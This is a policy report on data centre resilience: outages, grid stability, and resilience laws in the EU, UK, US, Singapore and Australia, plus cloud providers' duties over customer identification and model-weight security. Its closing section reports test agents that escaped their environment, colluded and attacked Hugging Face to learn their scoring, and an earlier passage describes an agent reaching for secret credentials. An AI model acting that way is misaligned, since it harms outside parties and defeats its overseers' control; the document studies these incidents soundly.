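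The outages affected banking and payments, according to Kahn's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026). Customers who had spread their work across several groups of data centres in the region, the usual precaution, were still exposed because the strikes disrupted two of the Emirates region's three groups. A copy in another country would have been safer, but banks often have to keep customer data in their own country. Bahrain had a second disruption later in March, which w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026) attributes to drone activity, citing Reuters.

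Those who suffer an attack like this bear most of its cost. The owner pays for damage to the building unless it bought separate war insurance, which becomes expensive or unavailable once a conflict begins. The AWS customer agreement lists war among the events that excuse AWS from meeting its obligations, so customers generally have no claim for their losses either.

A state that carries out an unlawful attack legally owes compensation but seldom pays it. Iraq paid $52.4 billion for its 1990 invasion of Kuwait, but only because the UN Security Council took a share of its oil revenue, and the payments ended in 2022. An attacker may also argue that its target was lawful. The laws of war protect civilian property unless it makes an effective contribution to military action, and a cloud provider may serve an army and a hospital from the same building, which the hospital would have no way of knowing.

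The remaining protections against attack are the host country's air defences, over which a cloud provider has little influence, and the data centre's location, over which it has a great deal. In May 2025 the United States and the Emirates announced plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Cheap energy and willing investors are good reasons to build there, but a company that does so also accepts a risk of war on behalf of customers who may never consider where the data centre is.

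### When data centres leave the grid at once

Data centres can also destabilise the grid, where supply and demand have to match from second to second. If a large block of demand vanishes, power stations suddenly produce too much, and the grid's frequency and voltage rise. If either rises far enough, power stations shut down to protect themselves, which can cause a blackout.

Northern Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centres. At about 7 pm on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester (a device that protects equipment from surges) failed on a high-voltage line there. The line's automatic controls tried to switch it back on several times, as designed, causing six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each one lowered the voltage for less than a tenth of a second.

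The data centres' backup equipment detected every voltage dip, and some of it was set to switch the building to its own power after three dips within a minute. About 60 data centres left the grid at almost the same time, cutting demand by some 1,500 megawatts, about a seventh of New York City's peak. The grid's frequency rose from its normal 60 hertz to 60.047, and the voltage in places rose to about 7% above normal, so grid operators had to switch off equipment that was raising the voltage. Many data centres stayed on backup power for hours because staff had to reconnect them by hand.

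Nobody lost power, and it is hard to say that anyone did anything wrong. The utility's equipment cleared each short circuit correctly, and the data centres' equipment protected their tenants, which is what the tenants pay for. An operator that stays connected through a few dips takes a small risk with its customers' servers for the benefit of other grid users. Service credits strengthen the incentive to disconnect, since no operator owes one for leaving the grid too early.

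The eastern American grid is big enough to absorb such a loss. Texas has a much smaller grid of its own, and its operator, ERCOT, has estimated that it can safely lose about 2,600 megawatts of demand at once. The Abilene and Shackelford campuses described earlier are designed for a total of about 3,200 megawatts. They will generate some of that power on site, but a single fault that disconnected both neighbouring campuses might still destabilise the state's grid.

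The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces reliability standards for the grid. It reviewed the Virginia event in January 2025, and in September it sent grid companies a formal alert about large loads, recommending better models of how data centres behave in a disturbance and clearer technical terms for connecting them. Recipients had to reply but did not have to follow the advice. NERC's standards are written for the companies that generate and carry electricity, so a utility has to put any requirement on a data centre into the connection agreement.

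### Who can make a data centre wait or switch off

American states have traditionally decided how a factory or data centre connects to the grid. In October 2025 the energy secretary asked FERC, the federal regulator, to set national terms for customers above 20 megawatts that connect directly to transmission lines. FERC started with PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and 12 other states, and in December told it to write clear rules for data centres that share a site with a power station. The June 2026 order mentioned earlier covered all six grid operators under FERC's authority. Supporters want one set of rules and faster connections. The states object mainly that they, unlike FERC, answer to local households for the size of electricity bills.

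ERCOT is largely outside FERC's authority, so Texas wrote its own law. Senate Bill 6, signed in June 2025, covers customers that need at least 75 megawatts. Those connecting after 2025 must install equipment that lets the utility cut them off in an emergency, before or alongside other customers. ERCOT can also tell some of them to use their backup generators when power runs short. Developers must say whether they have asked for similar connections elsewhere in Texas, because many apply for several and build one. Memories of the February 2021 winter storm helped the bill. The storm left millions of Texas homes without power and, by the state's count, killed 246 people.

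With curtailment, unlike in the Virginia event, ERCOT knows in advance how much demand will drop and when, so it can match supply to demand. A data centre in Texas must therefore stay connected during a brief voltage dip but disconnect when ERCOT tells it to.

If such an order stops a cloud customer's chips, the provider will probably say that the government order excuses the outage. An AI developer can avoid much of the damage by saving its training run and pausing, but a hospital using an AI service at that moment can't pause patient care. The law doesn't distinguish between the two when they share a building, so the cloud provider has to decide which servers to keep running on the generators.

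In August 2026 Texas also paused approvals for large new loads. A pause protects existing customers from connections that the grid can't yet support, but developers who have already leased land and ordered chips pay for the delay.

### What European data centres have to report

Regulators need to know about demand to plan for it. The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing power to report each year. This threshold is low, equivalent to roughly 400 H100s with their servers. Sites used only for defence or civil protection are exempt. The first reports were due in September 2024, and later ones have been due every May.

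Operators report who owns and runs the site, its floor area and installed power, and how much electricity and water it used. They also report its temperature settings, the heat it reused, its renewable energy and the volume of data it handled. The European Commission uses these figures to calculate measures such as power usage effectiveness, which is the site's total electricity divided by the part that reaches the computers. A score of 1.5 means that for every unit of electricity the computers use, another half unit goes to cooling, lighting and losses.

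National authorities and the Commission see the figures for individual sites, but the public mostly sees totals for each country because the detailed rules keep individual results confidential. Operators argue that competitors could use the site figures to work out a rival's capacity and how busy it is. This is a fair point for a colocation company with one big tenant, but the confidentiality also means that people living beside a data centre may be unable to find out from the EU database how much water it uses.

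The reports also contain little information about AI. They don't include the customers' names or whether the customers were training a model or storing photographs. Because the reports cover the previous year, grid operators can't use them to predict how a data centre will respond to a voltage dip. They have to get that information from the data centre operator, who may have to ask the battery manufacturer.

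## Laws that treat data centres as critical infrastructure

Some laws treat data centres much like power stations or waterworks, and try to make sure that they keep running. The people who depend on a data centre's tenants can't negotiate terms with its operator, as the tenants can. Tan Kiat How, a Singaporean minister, told parliament in October 2026 that when a data centre fails, "many services can be affected at once", according to The Straits Times' *Major data centres to meet stricter security, resilience rules*.

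Most of these laws define which companies they cover, usually by sector and size, and require them to secure their systems, plan for breakdowns and report serious incidents within a fixed number of hours. These duties apply whatever the companies' contracts say. A regulator can inspect the companies, order improvements and fine those that don't comply.

### One failed pump under NIS2

The European Union's main law of this kind is the NIS2 Directive of 2022, which covers 18 sectors. A directive takes effect through national laws, and member states had until October 2024 to pass them. The Dutch law took effect on 15 August 2026 and applies to about 8,100 organisations plus government bodies, according to Legal 500's *Dutch NIS2 Implementation Completed* (2026). In France, the National Assembly approved a bill on 17 November 2026 by 464 votes to 64, but a joint committee with the Senate still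 has to settle the text, according to ChannelNews' *L'Assemblée nationale adopte la loi Résilience en première lecture* (2026).

Suppose the overheated hall from the hospital example is in Rotterdam and its operator has 300 staff. NIS2 covers cloud and data centre companies with at least 50 staff, and smaller ones if their turnover and balance sheet both exceed €10 million. It generally classes those with at least 250 staff as "essential" and the rest as "important". The operator must register with the Dutch authorities, which allow no grace period for late registration.

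The operator must then protect its systems against "all hazards", which include fires and power cuts as well as hackers. The EU's detailed rules for digital companies mention failures of ventilation and air conditioning, and require regular tests of the protections. An operator would struggle to justify leaving a standby pump untested for a year. Its directors have to approve and supervise these measures, and can be personally liable if they don't.

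The EU's rules require a data centre operator to report any complete loss of service, however short, and an outage of 20 or 30 minutes can be enough to require a report from digital companies, according to Legal 500. The operator must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the failure, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report a month after that. If the pump seizes at 2 am on a Monday and the hall is down until 8 am, the regulator may not hear about the outage until 18 hours after it ends. Amazon's October 2025 outage lasted about 14 and a half hours, so it would also have ended before a 24-hour warning was due. The reports mostly help regulators to learn from failures and warn other companies, and they come too late to help the hospital that night.

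The cloud provider that rents the hall would also have to report, as would the hospital if the outage seriously disrupted its care, so one pump failure could lead to three reports. The French bill would create a single online portal for reports to four French authorities, which would avoid some duplication inside France.

The regulator can inspect an essential company at any time, but an important one only when there is some sign that the company has broken the rules. The maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for essential companies, and at least €7 million or 1.4% for important ones, whichever is higher. Fines go to the state, so the stroke patient would still have to sue for compensation.

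Cloud and data centre companies are regulated by the country where they have their main EU establishment. For several of the largest, that is probably Ireland or Luxembourg, so French regulators may have to rely on regulators there to investigate an outage that mostly affected French users.

### The Critical Entities Resilience Directive

The EU adopted the Critical Entities Resilience Directive on the same day as NIS2, as a companion law. It covers physical threats such as floods, sabotage and terrorism. The directive gave governments until July 2026 to name the operators whose failure would disrupt essential services. Those operators must assess their risks, protect their sites and report serious incidents within 24 hours.

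The main duties in the EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive don't apply to digital infrastructure, including data centres, although the directive seems well suited to them after the drone strikes in the Gulf. The EU reasoned that NIS2 already requires those companies to protect their buildings. If a government names a data centre as critical, the main effect is that NIS2 treats the operator as essential whatever its size.

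The directive matters more to the electricity companies that supply data centres, because its duties apply to them in full. An EU grid company that ignored a sign of moisture in a transformer, as National Grid did before the Heathrow fire, might be in breach.

### When financial regulators oversee the cloud

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, addresses banks' growing reliance on computing rented from a few suppliers that financial regulators had no power to inspect. It requires banks, insurers and exchanges to test their systems, keep a register of their technology suppliers and plan how they would stop using one. It also lets the three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets designate suppliers as critical and oversee them directly.

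On 18 November 2025 the authorities designated 19 companies. They include the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle and IBM, and two data centre operators, Equinix and Digital Realty's European subsidiary InterXion. The rest include telecoms groups such as Orange and IT firms such as SAP and Accenture. The list does not include any chip makers, OpenAI or Anthropic, although the authorities could add an AI developer if enough banks came to depend on it.

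One of the three authorities leads oversight of each company. The lead authority can demand documents, inspect sites and make recommendations, and the company has 60 days to accept a recommendation or explain why it won't. A company that withholds information can face a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. The maximum total is about 0.5% of a year's turnover, a quarter of the NIS2 percentage.

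These penalties don't apply to a company that rejects a recommendation, but national regulators can order banks to stop using its services. That threat is serious for a mid-sized IT firm but much less credible against AWS, because moving Europe's banks off AWS quickly might cause the disruption the law is meant to prevent.

Since the designations, the authorities have mostly carried out examinations, which they conduct in private. They don't appear to have announced a penalty against any of the 19 by early December 2026. Britain has a similar scheme, and its finance ministry designated five more suppliers in November 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. British regulators oversee only the services these suppliers provide to the financial sector, and the government expects to keep the list short.

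### The UK bill in December 2026

*Data centres*, a briefing for MPs by Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues (2026), notes that the UK government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. The label brought closer government support but no new legal duties. Britain's existing rules, the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, cover cloud providers but not data centres as such.

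The government introduced the *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* on 12 November 2025 to update those regulations. According to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, it would cover data centres that serve other companies if their computers can draw at least 1 megawatt, and data centres that serve only their owner if their computers can draw at least 10 megawatts. These thresholds are enough power for very roughly 800 and 8,000 H100s, including their servers. Ofcom, the communications regulator, would supervise the data centres. The bill would also cover operators based abroad if they provide the service in the UK.

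The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require operators to send a first report of an incident within 24 hours and a full report within 72 hours, and to tell customers who are likely to be affected. As introduced, it allows fines of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover for the most serious breaches, and up to £10 million or 2% for others. The bill also covers companies that manage other firms' IT, and lets regulators designate critical suppliers to essential services. Mondaq's *The UK Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* lists these suppliers among the newly covered groups.

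The bill was not yet law in early December 2026, so Ofcom could not yet fine a data centre under it. MPs debated it again in late November, after the House of Lords had added a clause on AI agents, and ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* still called it "upcoming" at the start of December.

In the last week of November, a cyber attack disrupted online services at the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays British benefits and pensions. The bill as it stood would not have covered the department. Ministers plan an amendment requiring a review of whether to include government services, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026). South Korea extended its data centre rules from private companies to public sites only after the Daejeon fire.

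The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* announces a separate plan to ban ransom payments by providers of critical national infrastructure, and the ban may cover data centres. If it does, an operator with locked systems would have to rebuild them from backups, even if its tenants asked it to pay.

### The unfinished American rule

The United States has no general law that requires data centres to secure their systems or prepare for failures. Congress passed a reporting law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), in 2022, but companies don't have to follow it until the cybersecurity agency CISA issues a final rule.

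A rule CISA proposed in April 2024 would give companies 72 hours to report a serious cyber incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment, and would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rule and a later target of September 2026, then sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October. It was still under review on 10 November, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). The rule is expected to take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). Until then, companies can use CISA's voluntary form, which now includes more detailed questions about the attackers' methods.

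The proposed rule covers most companies above the official small-business size in 16 sectors, including information technology, so it should reach the large cloud providers and probably the large chip companies. It counts an event as an incident only if the event puts a system at risk "without lawful authority". The failures caused by CyrusOne's badly drained cooling towers and Amazon's faulty address program would probably not qualify, because nobody broke in.

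CIRCIA also sets no fine for late reporting. According to Poireault (2026), in *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*, CISA can request information from a company that has not reported, then issue a subpoena, then have the Justice Department take the company to court, where a judge can punish it for contempt. This process takes far longer than the 72-hour reporting deadline.

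### Australia and Singapore

Australia extended its Security of Critical Infrastructure Act to data storage and processing companies in 2021. The extension mainly covers those that serve the government or hold important data for other critical operators. They must report the most serious cyber incidents within 12 hours and others within 72. Fines are mostly well under A$1 million, but the government's emergency powers are unusually strong. In a serious incident it can order a company to act and, as a last resort, send in its own cyber specialists.

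Singapore's parliament passed the Digital Infrastructure Bill on 7 October 2026. Data centre companies will need a licence if they earn at least S$100 million a year from users in Singapore, averaged over three years, or if their operations need at least 10 megawatts. About two-thirds of the country's 70 data centres meet at least one of these thresholds, according to The Straits Times. Licensees must plan for fires, floods, power cuts and misconfigured systems, so the rules cover accidents as well as attacks. Changes to the Cybersecurity Act will bring most large data centres under reporting rules similar to those for existing critical operators, which must report incidents within two hours.

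| Law | Who it covers | First report due | Maximum fine | Does it reach chip makers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 (EU) | Medium and large cloud and data centre companies, among 18 sectors | 24 hours | At least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover | Yes, factories in the EU, as "important" companies |
| Critical Entities Resilience Directive (EU) | Operators that governments name; main duties exclude digital infrastructure | 24 hours | Each country decides | No |
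| DORA (EU) | Financial firms and designated technology suppliers | Financial firms: 4 hours after judging an incident major, and at most 24 after noticing it | Suppliers: 1% of daily turnover per day for six months | None designated |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (UK, not yet law) | Data centres from 1 MW, or 10 MW if only for the owner's use | 24 hours | £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | Only if a regulator designates one as a critical supplier |
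| CIRCIA (US, no final rule yet) | Most larger companies in 16 sectors | 72 hours; 24 for ransom payments | None; subpoena and court action | Probably the large ones |
| Security of Critical Infrastructure Act (Australia) | Data companies serving government or other critical operators | 12 hours for the most serious | Mostly under A$1 million | No |
| Digital Infrastructure Bill and Cybersecurity Act (Singapore) | Data centres from 10 MW or S$100 million revenue | Probably 2 hours | S$1 million or 10% of turnover in Singapore | No |

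NIS2 covers chip makers because its listed sectors include the manufacture of electronic products. It applies to the security of the factory's own systems, so a foundry in Germany would have to report a cyberattack that stopped its production line. Flaws in the chips the foundry sells come under the Cyber Resilience Act. Most AI accelerators are made in Taiwan, where NIS2 does not apply, and European data centres can only ask their suppliers about security there.

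### How well these laws fit AI

These laws work reasonably well when an AI service stops because a data hall overheats or an intruder shuts down its servers, but less well when someone uses normally running computers to do harm.

If a criminal rents 500 GPUs and uses them to break into a bank, the bank has to report the attack, but the cloud provider does not, because it delivered the service it had promised. For model theft, the duty to report may depend on how the thief got in. If an intruder breaks into the provider's systems and copies a customer's weights, NIS2 treats that as a significant incident even if nothing stops working. If the thief logs in with the customer's stolen password, the provider may argue that its own security never failed. The AI developer may not have to report the theft either, although one that sells online access to its model might count as a cloud provider under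 NIS2, whose definition can include online software. Regulators have yet to settle the question.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face was the victim, so a law like NIS2 could have required it to report the attack. OpenAI knew far more about the agents, but it probably would not have had to report anything under the same law, because its service to customers had not failed.

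The laws also cover some data centres whose failure would matter little to the public. The operator of a 20-megawatt hall that trains a new model has much the same duties as the operator of one that runs hospital software, but a day's failure at the training hall would mainly delay a product by a day. A regulator could reasonably inspect the hall running hospital software first, but it may not know which hall that is, because the laws don't generally require operators to report what their tenants are computing.

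### Should they cover what AI systems do?

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed a "kill switch" amendment to the UK bill that would let the state intervene if an AI model malfunctioned or someone turned it into a weapon. A similar amendment by the MP Sobel, in *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, would apply when an AI system "used or deployed by a data centre" helped to compromise an important network. A data centre's tenants usually deploy the AI systems, so this wording might miss the most likely case, a customer's model running on rented servers.

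The government replied that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", Mondaq reports. This objection is strong against shutting down a whole data centre, because that would also stop other systems hosted there, such as a hospital's, and would not stop a model running in Texas. It is weaker against shutting down a single customer's servers, which a cloud provider can already do. The bill as introduced would also let ministers give regulated companies binding orders on national security grounds, so it may already cover some of what the amendments would require.

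The Lords' clause on AI agents is narrower. It lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent. Miller, in *Cyber security*, objects that "you can't lose oversight you never had", and wants companies to keep track of what their agents do. His firm, HelmGuard, monitors AI agents and would profit from such a duty, but he gives a useful example. An agent inside the firm tried to fetch secret credentials from live systems, and the defences stopped it. Because nothing broke, the bill would let a company choose whether to report a near miss like that. When an MP asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, he said he might have to write to her.

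In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, the minister Narayan (2026) told MPs in October 2026 that the government would consider how the bill could better protect essential services against emerging threats, and would set up a specialist team for major incidents involving AI agents. According to ITPro, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The centre found that the attackers were exploiting old weaknesses, only faster and more cheaply, which supports enforcing ordinary security duties before creating new ones for AI.

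Industry's main complaint is that the rules overlap. Under the UK bill, a cloud provider that runs its own data centres could have to follow two sets of rules for the same building, and Microsoft has asked for an exemption. The US national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, has responded to similar worries by saying that "a lot of attention" went into fitting CIRCIA's rule around existing duties (Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026)). Microsoft's point seems fair, since a second report about the same outage rarely makes anyone safer. The government itself cited the principle that "we regulate only where we must" when it made the case for the bill in a parliamentary debate published by Westminster Brief.

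Some Singaporean MPs worried that the new rules would drive investment to neighbouring countries. Having to report incidents and test pumps probably has little effect on where companies invest. Powering a data centre costs four times as much in Britain as in the United States, according to research that Clark and colleagues cite. In August 2026, four operators accepted 200 megawatts of new capacity in Singapore while stricter rules were on the way. An operator that moved abroad but still served British customers would remain subject to the UK bill. Rules about what AI systems do during training would be the most likely to push work abroad, because a developer can train a model in one country and sell it in another.

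## What cloud providers owe for the models and customers they host

Resilience laws do not settle what a cloud provider should do about a customer who uses its computers to break the law or about a thief who copies a customer's model. The provider sees only part of either problem, but often more than anyone else outside the customer's company.

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that governments should supervise the most powerful AI models through cloud providers. Governments mostly rely on developers to report what they are training, and have few ways to check. But training such a model takes many thousands of chips, and few companies can supply that many. A regulator could therefore check most of the leading developers through a handful of providers. Governments already use airlines and banks this way, requiring them to check who their customers are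 and turn some away.

Heim and colleagues propose that a cloud provider protect models from theft (as "securer"), keep records of who uses its chips ("record keeper"), verify what large customers tell it ("verifier") and cut off customers that break the rules ("enforcer"). The provider would have these duties only toward customers with enough compute to build or run a leading model.

| Role | What the provider can observe | What it cannot see | What it does today |
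|---|---|---|---|
| Securer | Who enters the building, which firmware the servers run, odd network traffic | Whether a customer's employee has copied the model to a laptop | Guards the site, patches servers, keeps customers' machines separate |
| Record keeper | Names, payment details, internet addresses, chips rented and for how long | Whether a false name hides someone else | Keeps records for billing, fraud checks and legal requests |
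| Verifier | Power draw, chip activity, traffic between servers | The code, the training data and the purpose of the work | Watches for faults and poor performance; seldom checks what a customer says it is training |
| Enforcer | Unpaid bills, complaints, signs of abuse | Which model is running | Suspends accounts that break its terms |

### Who protects a model on rented machines

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards, and the developer can't take back the stolen copy. Under the shared responsibility model, the cloud provider's duties include making sure discarded disks hold no customer data, while the developer decides which employees can access the weights.

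*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the kind of attacker a system should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
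| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

In 2024, Heim and colleagues judged that a careful developer using a careful provider was probably safe from most opportunistic attackers but almost certainly not from state-backed hackers. That level of protection is roughly SL2. A developer can't raise it alone, because an attacker who takes over a server through a flaw like the one in AMI's firmware doesn't need an employee's password. Heim and colleagues suggest that governments set higher security standards for any provider able to host the training of a leading model, as they already do for providers that hold defence data.

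The EU's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" (broadly, one of the most capable) to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. A developer that owns none of the infrastructure still has this duty, so it has to get the necessary protection from its provider by contract.

A developer can show that it complies by following the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Under the code, developers must set a security goal that covers at least insiders and non-state outside attackers. They must also track every copy of an unreleased model's weights, encrypt the copies in storage and in transit, restrict physical access to the machines that hold them, and report a serious security breach within five days of learning about it. A draft would have required at least RAND's SL3, but the final version doesn't specify a level.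 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code, while Meta refused. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers for breaking the underlying legal duties.

Some developers have made more specific commitments. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted a security standard that was meant to stop most thieves from taking its model weights, but not the most capable states. One of its measures limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If the limit were 10 megabytes a second, copying two terabytes of weights would take more than two days, which would give security staff time to notice. Google DeepMind's safety framework uses RAND's security levels to recommend stronger protection as its models become more capable.

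Cloud providers' promises are mostly about their own staff. According to *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025, Harvard Journal of Law & Technology), Amazon Web Services offers machines on which its staff cannot access customers' data, even during maintenance. Microsoft denies its employees access by default, and Google's terms are less explicit. All three also offer confidential computing, in which the chip keeps data encrypted or sealed off while processing it. This matters for model weights, because a server otherwise has to decrypt them to run the model.

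If a thief stole a model's weights, the developer would have to explain the loss to the European Commission, while the provider would probably owe only what its contract required. A small developer may not know which security level its provider could meet.

### What billing records can show

Providers already keep much of the data that Heim and colleagues want them to record. They interviewed six providers of different sizes between October 2023 and February 2024, and many of these collected data on chip and network activity to improve their service. A customer can give a false name or hide its internet address, but it can hardly hide how many chips it rented or for how long, because the provider assigns the chips and bills for them.

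A provider can use these two figures to roughly estimate how much computing a customer could have done. It multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the length of the rental and a realistic rate of use, which Heim and colleagues assume to be 34% in one example. If the provider also measures chip activity or power use, it can replace the assumed rate with a better estimate.

The provider can also often guess from chip use and network traffic whether a large customer is training a model or running one for the public, though it can't tell from these what the model is for. A big training run keeps tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, and the chips exchange data in regular patterns but send little to the outside world. When a model answers the public's questions, its traffic rises and falls with the number of people using it.

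Heim and colleagues would let providers keep most records themselves and hand them over after a legal request or a suspected violation. Providers would report to governments automatically only for very large training runs. The records could help investigators trace a crime, but if the criminal who rented 500 GPUs to hack a bank used a stolen credit card, the trail might end with the card's owner.

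### The American identification proposal

The United States has spent almost six years on a rule that would require cloud providers to identify their foreign customers. President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose it on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) explains that foreign hackers rent American servers, use them to steal data or spy, and quickly move to new ones. Some rent through foreign resellers that may not record who their customers are and that American courts can't easily compel to help.

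Commerce asked for comments in September 2021, and the 21 it received showed that providers had no common practice, although most asked for an email address and a means of payment. President Biden's order on AI in October 2023 added a duty to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. Commerce combined the two orders in a proposed rule in January 2024.

Suppose a company in Lisbon asks an American cloud provider for 20,000 H100s for 90 days. Its Portuguese founder owns 45% of the company, an investor in Dubai owns 30%, and employees own the rest in small stakes. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* contains the full text of the proposal, which sets out what would happen.

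The provider first has to establish whether the customer and its beneficial owners are American. A beneficial owner is anyone who owns at least 25% of the company or has substantial control over it, so the founder and the investor both count. If the customer and its owners were all American, the rest of the rule would not apply.

Before opening the account, the provider collects the company's name, address, country of registration, source of payment, email address, phone number and the IP addresses it will connect from. It also collects the names and addresses of the two owners. It then checks the information against documents or by other methods.

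Suppose the founder's passport is in order but the investor's address doesn't match his papers. The rule would require the provider to have written procedures for such cases, without forcing it to refuse the company. The procedures could include asking for more evidence, opening the account with restrictions, monitoring it closely or turning the customer away. If the investor has moved house, the provider opens the account and records how it settled the discrepancy. It would have to keep the records for at least two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it.

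Commerce would receive an annual certificate describing the provider's procedures and stating how many foreign customers it had failed to verify and what it planned to do about them. Commerce would not automatically receive the company's name at this point.

The provider would have to send a separate report if it knew that the company was training a large model of the kind described in Biden's order, which set the reporting threshold at 10^26 operations. In 90 days, 20,000 H100s could do about 1.6 × 10^26 operations at full speed, using the 16-bit numbers common in training, or about 5 × 10^25 at 34% of full speed. The company could therefore exceed the threshold but probably wouldn't. The proposed rule covers deals that "could result" in such a model, and leaves Commerce to publish the technical test later. A cautious provider would probably ask the company what it was training and report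 the deal if the answer was unclear.

The report, due within 15 days, would name the customer and give the expected amount of computing, the start and finish dates, the type of chip and the measures protecting the model's weights. The company could keep training, because the proposal did not require providers to stop a run merely for being large. Commerce could restrict or ban a customer, or everyone in a country, after finding a pattern of malicious cyber activity.

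At the $7.80 per chip per hour used earlier, this rental would cost $337 million. The maximum civil penalty for a violation is twice the value of the transaction, or a fixed sum of at least $250,000 if that is higher. A provider that broke the rule over this contract could be fined up to about $674 million, enough to make even a large provider careful.

The company could also rent the chips through a reseller in Brazil. The reseller would then make the checks, and the American provider would have to make sure the reseller did them properly or stop working with it. The provider would know less about the company but would still answer to Commerce.

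A criminal could get past these checks with a stolen American identity. Five people could also each own 20% of a company, and none would count as a beneficial owner unless they had substantial control. Some of the 2021 commenters similarly argued that skilled hackers would avoid identification while honest customers filled in the forms.

Companies also objected to the cost and breadth of the proposed rule. i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, told Commerce that the rule's definition of covered services could include "virtually any service provided over the Internet" that accepts a user's input. That is an exaggeration, since the proposal covers only services on which customers can run software of their choice. But it includes free trials and sets no minimum size, so a firm renting out web servers for a few dollars a month would need a compliance programme.

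*Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, objected that the government had published little about the threat, although its declared emergency had lasted almost a decade. This objection is harder to answer, because without figures on how many attacks came from rented American servers, nobody outside the government could say whether the rule was worth its cost. Heim and colleagues avoid much of the problem by leaving out small customers, but their version would also miss most hackers, who need fewer than 20,000 chips.

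The proposal has not become law. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports. Trump's own 2021 order still stands, but AGORA still lists the rule as proposed, and Commerce had apparently not finished it by early December 2026. The export rule of November 2026 makes chip suppliers ask foreign data centres about their customers, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), but it doesn't replace the general identification duty. American providers therefore check customers mainly to get paid, prevent fraud and avoid dealing with people under sanctions.

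### Cutting a customer off

All large providers can close accounts, and their terms of use ban illegal or harmful activity. In September 2025 Microsoft stopped some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after The Guardian reported that the unit was keeping recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft said it had not looked at the customer's content, but its own business records, including how much storage the ministry used in the Netherlands, supported parts of the newspaper's account. Microsoft acted on those records only after journalists had told it what to look for.

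Stopping one dangerous model is harder than cutting off a customer, because the provider usually can't tell which model is running on which server. If it closed the account of the AI company in the hospital example, it would also stop the stroke scans. Heim and colleagues suggest milder steps, such as slowing a customer's work or giving it fewer chips during an investigation, and they want customers to be able to appeal. A provider acting alone has little reason to take these steps against a large customer, because a mistake could cost it hundreds of millions of dollars in rent and perhaps lead to a lawsuit.

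### When AI agents left their tests

Several times in 2026, AI agents being tested attacked or contacted systems outside their tests. These cases show how responsibility is divided when the customer does not intend to break the rules.

In the Hugging Face case mentioned earlier, OpenAI's agents attacked the company between 11 and 13 July, during a cybersecurity test that OpenAI was running. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, on 20 July, OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

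OpenAI later published its findings, and the research organisations METR and Redwood published their own reports. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test would score them.

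OpenAI chose to run the test and had to make sure its environment was sealed, regardless of who supplied the servers. It accepted that its agents were probably responsible, which is different from accepting legal liability. It also paused some of its training for two weeks.

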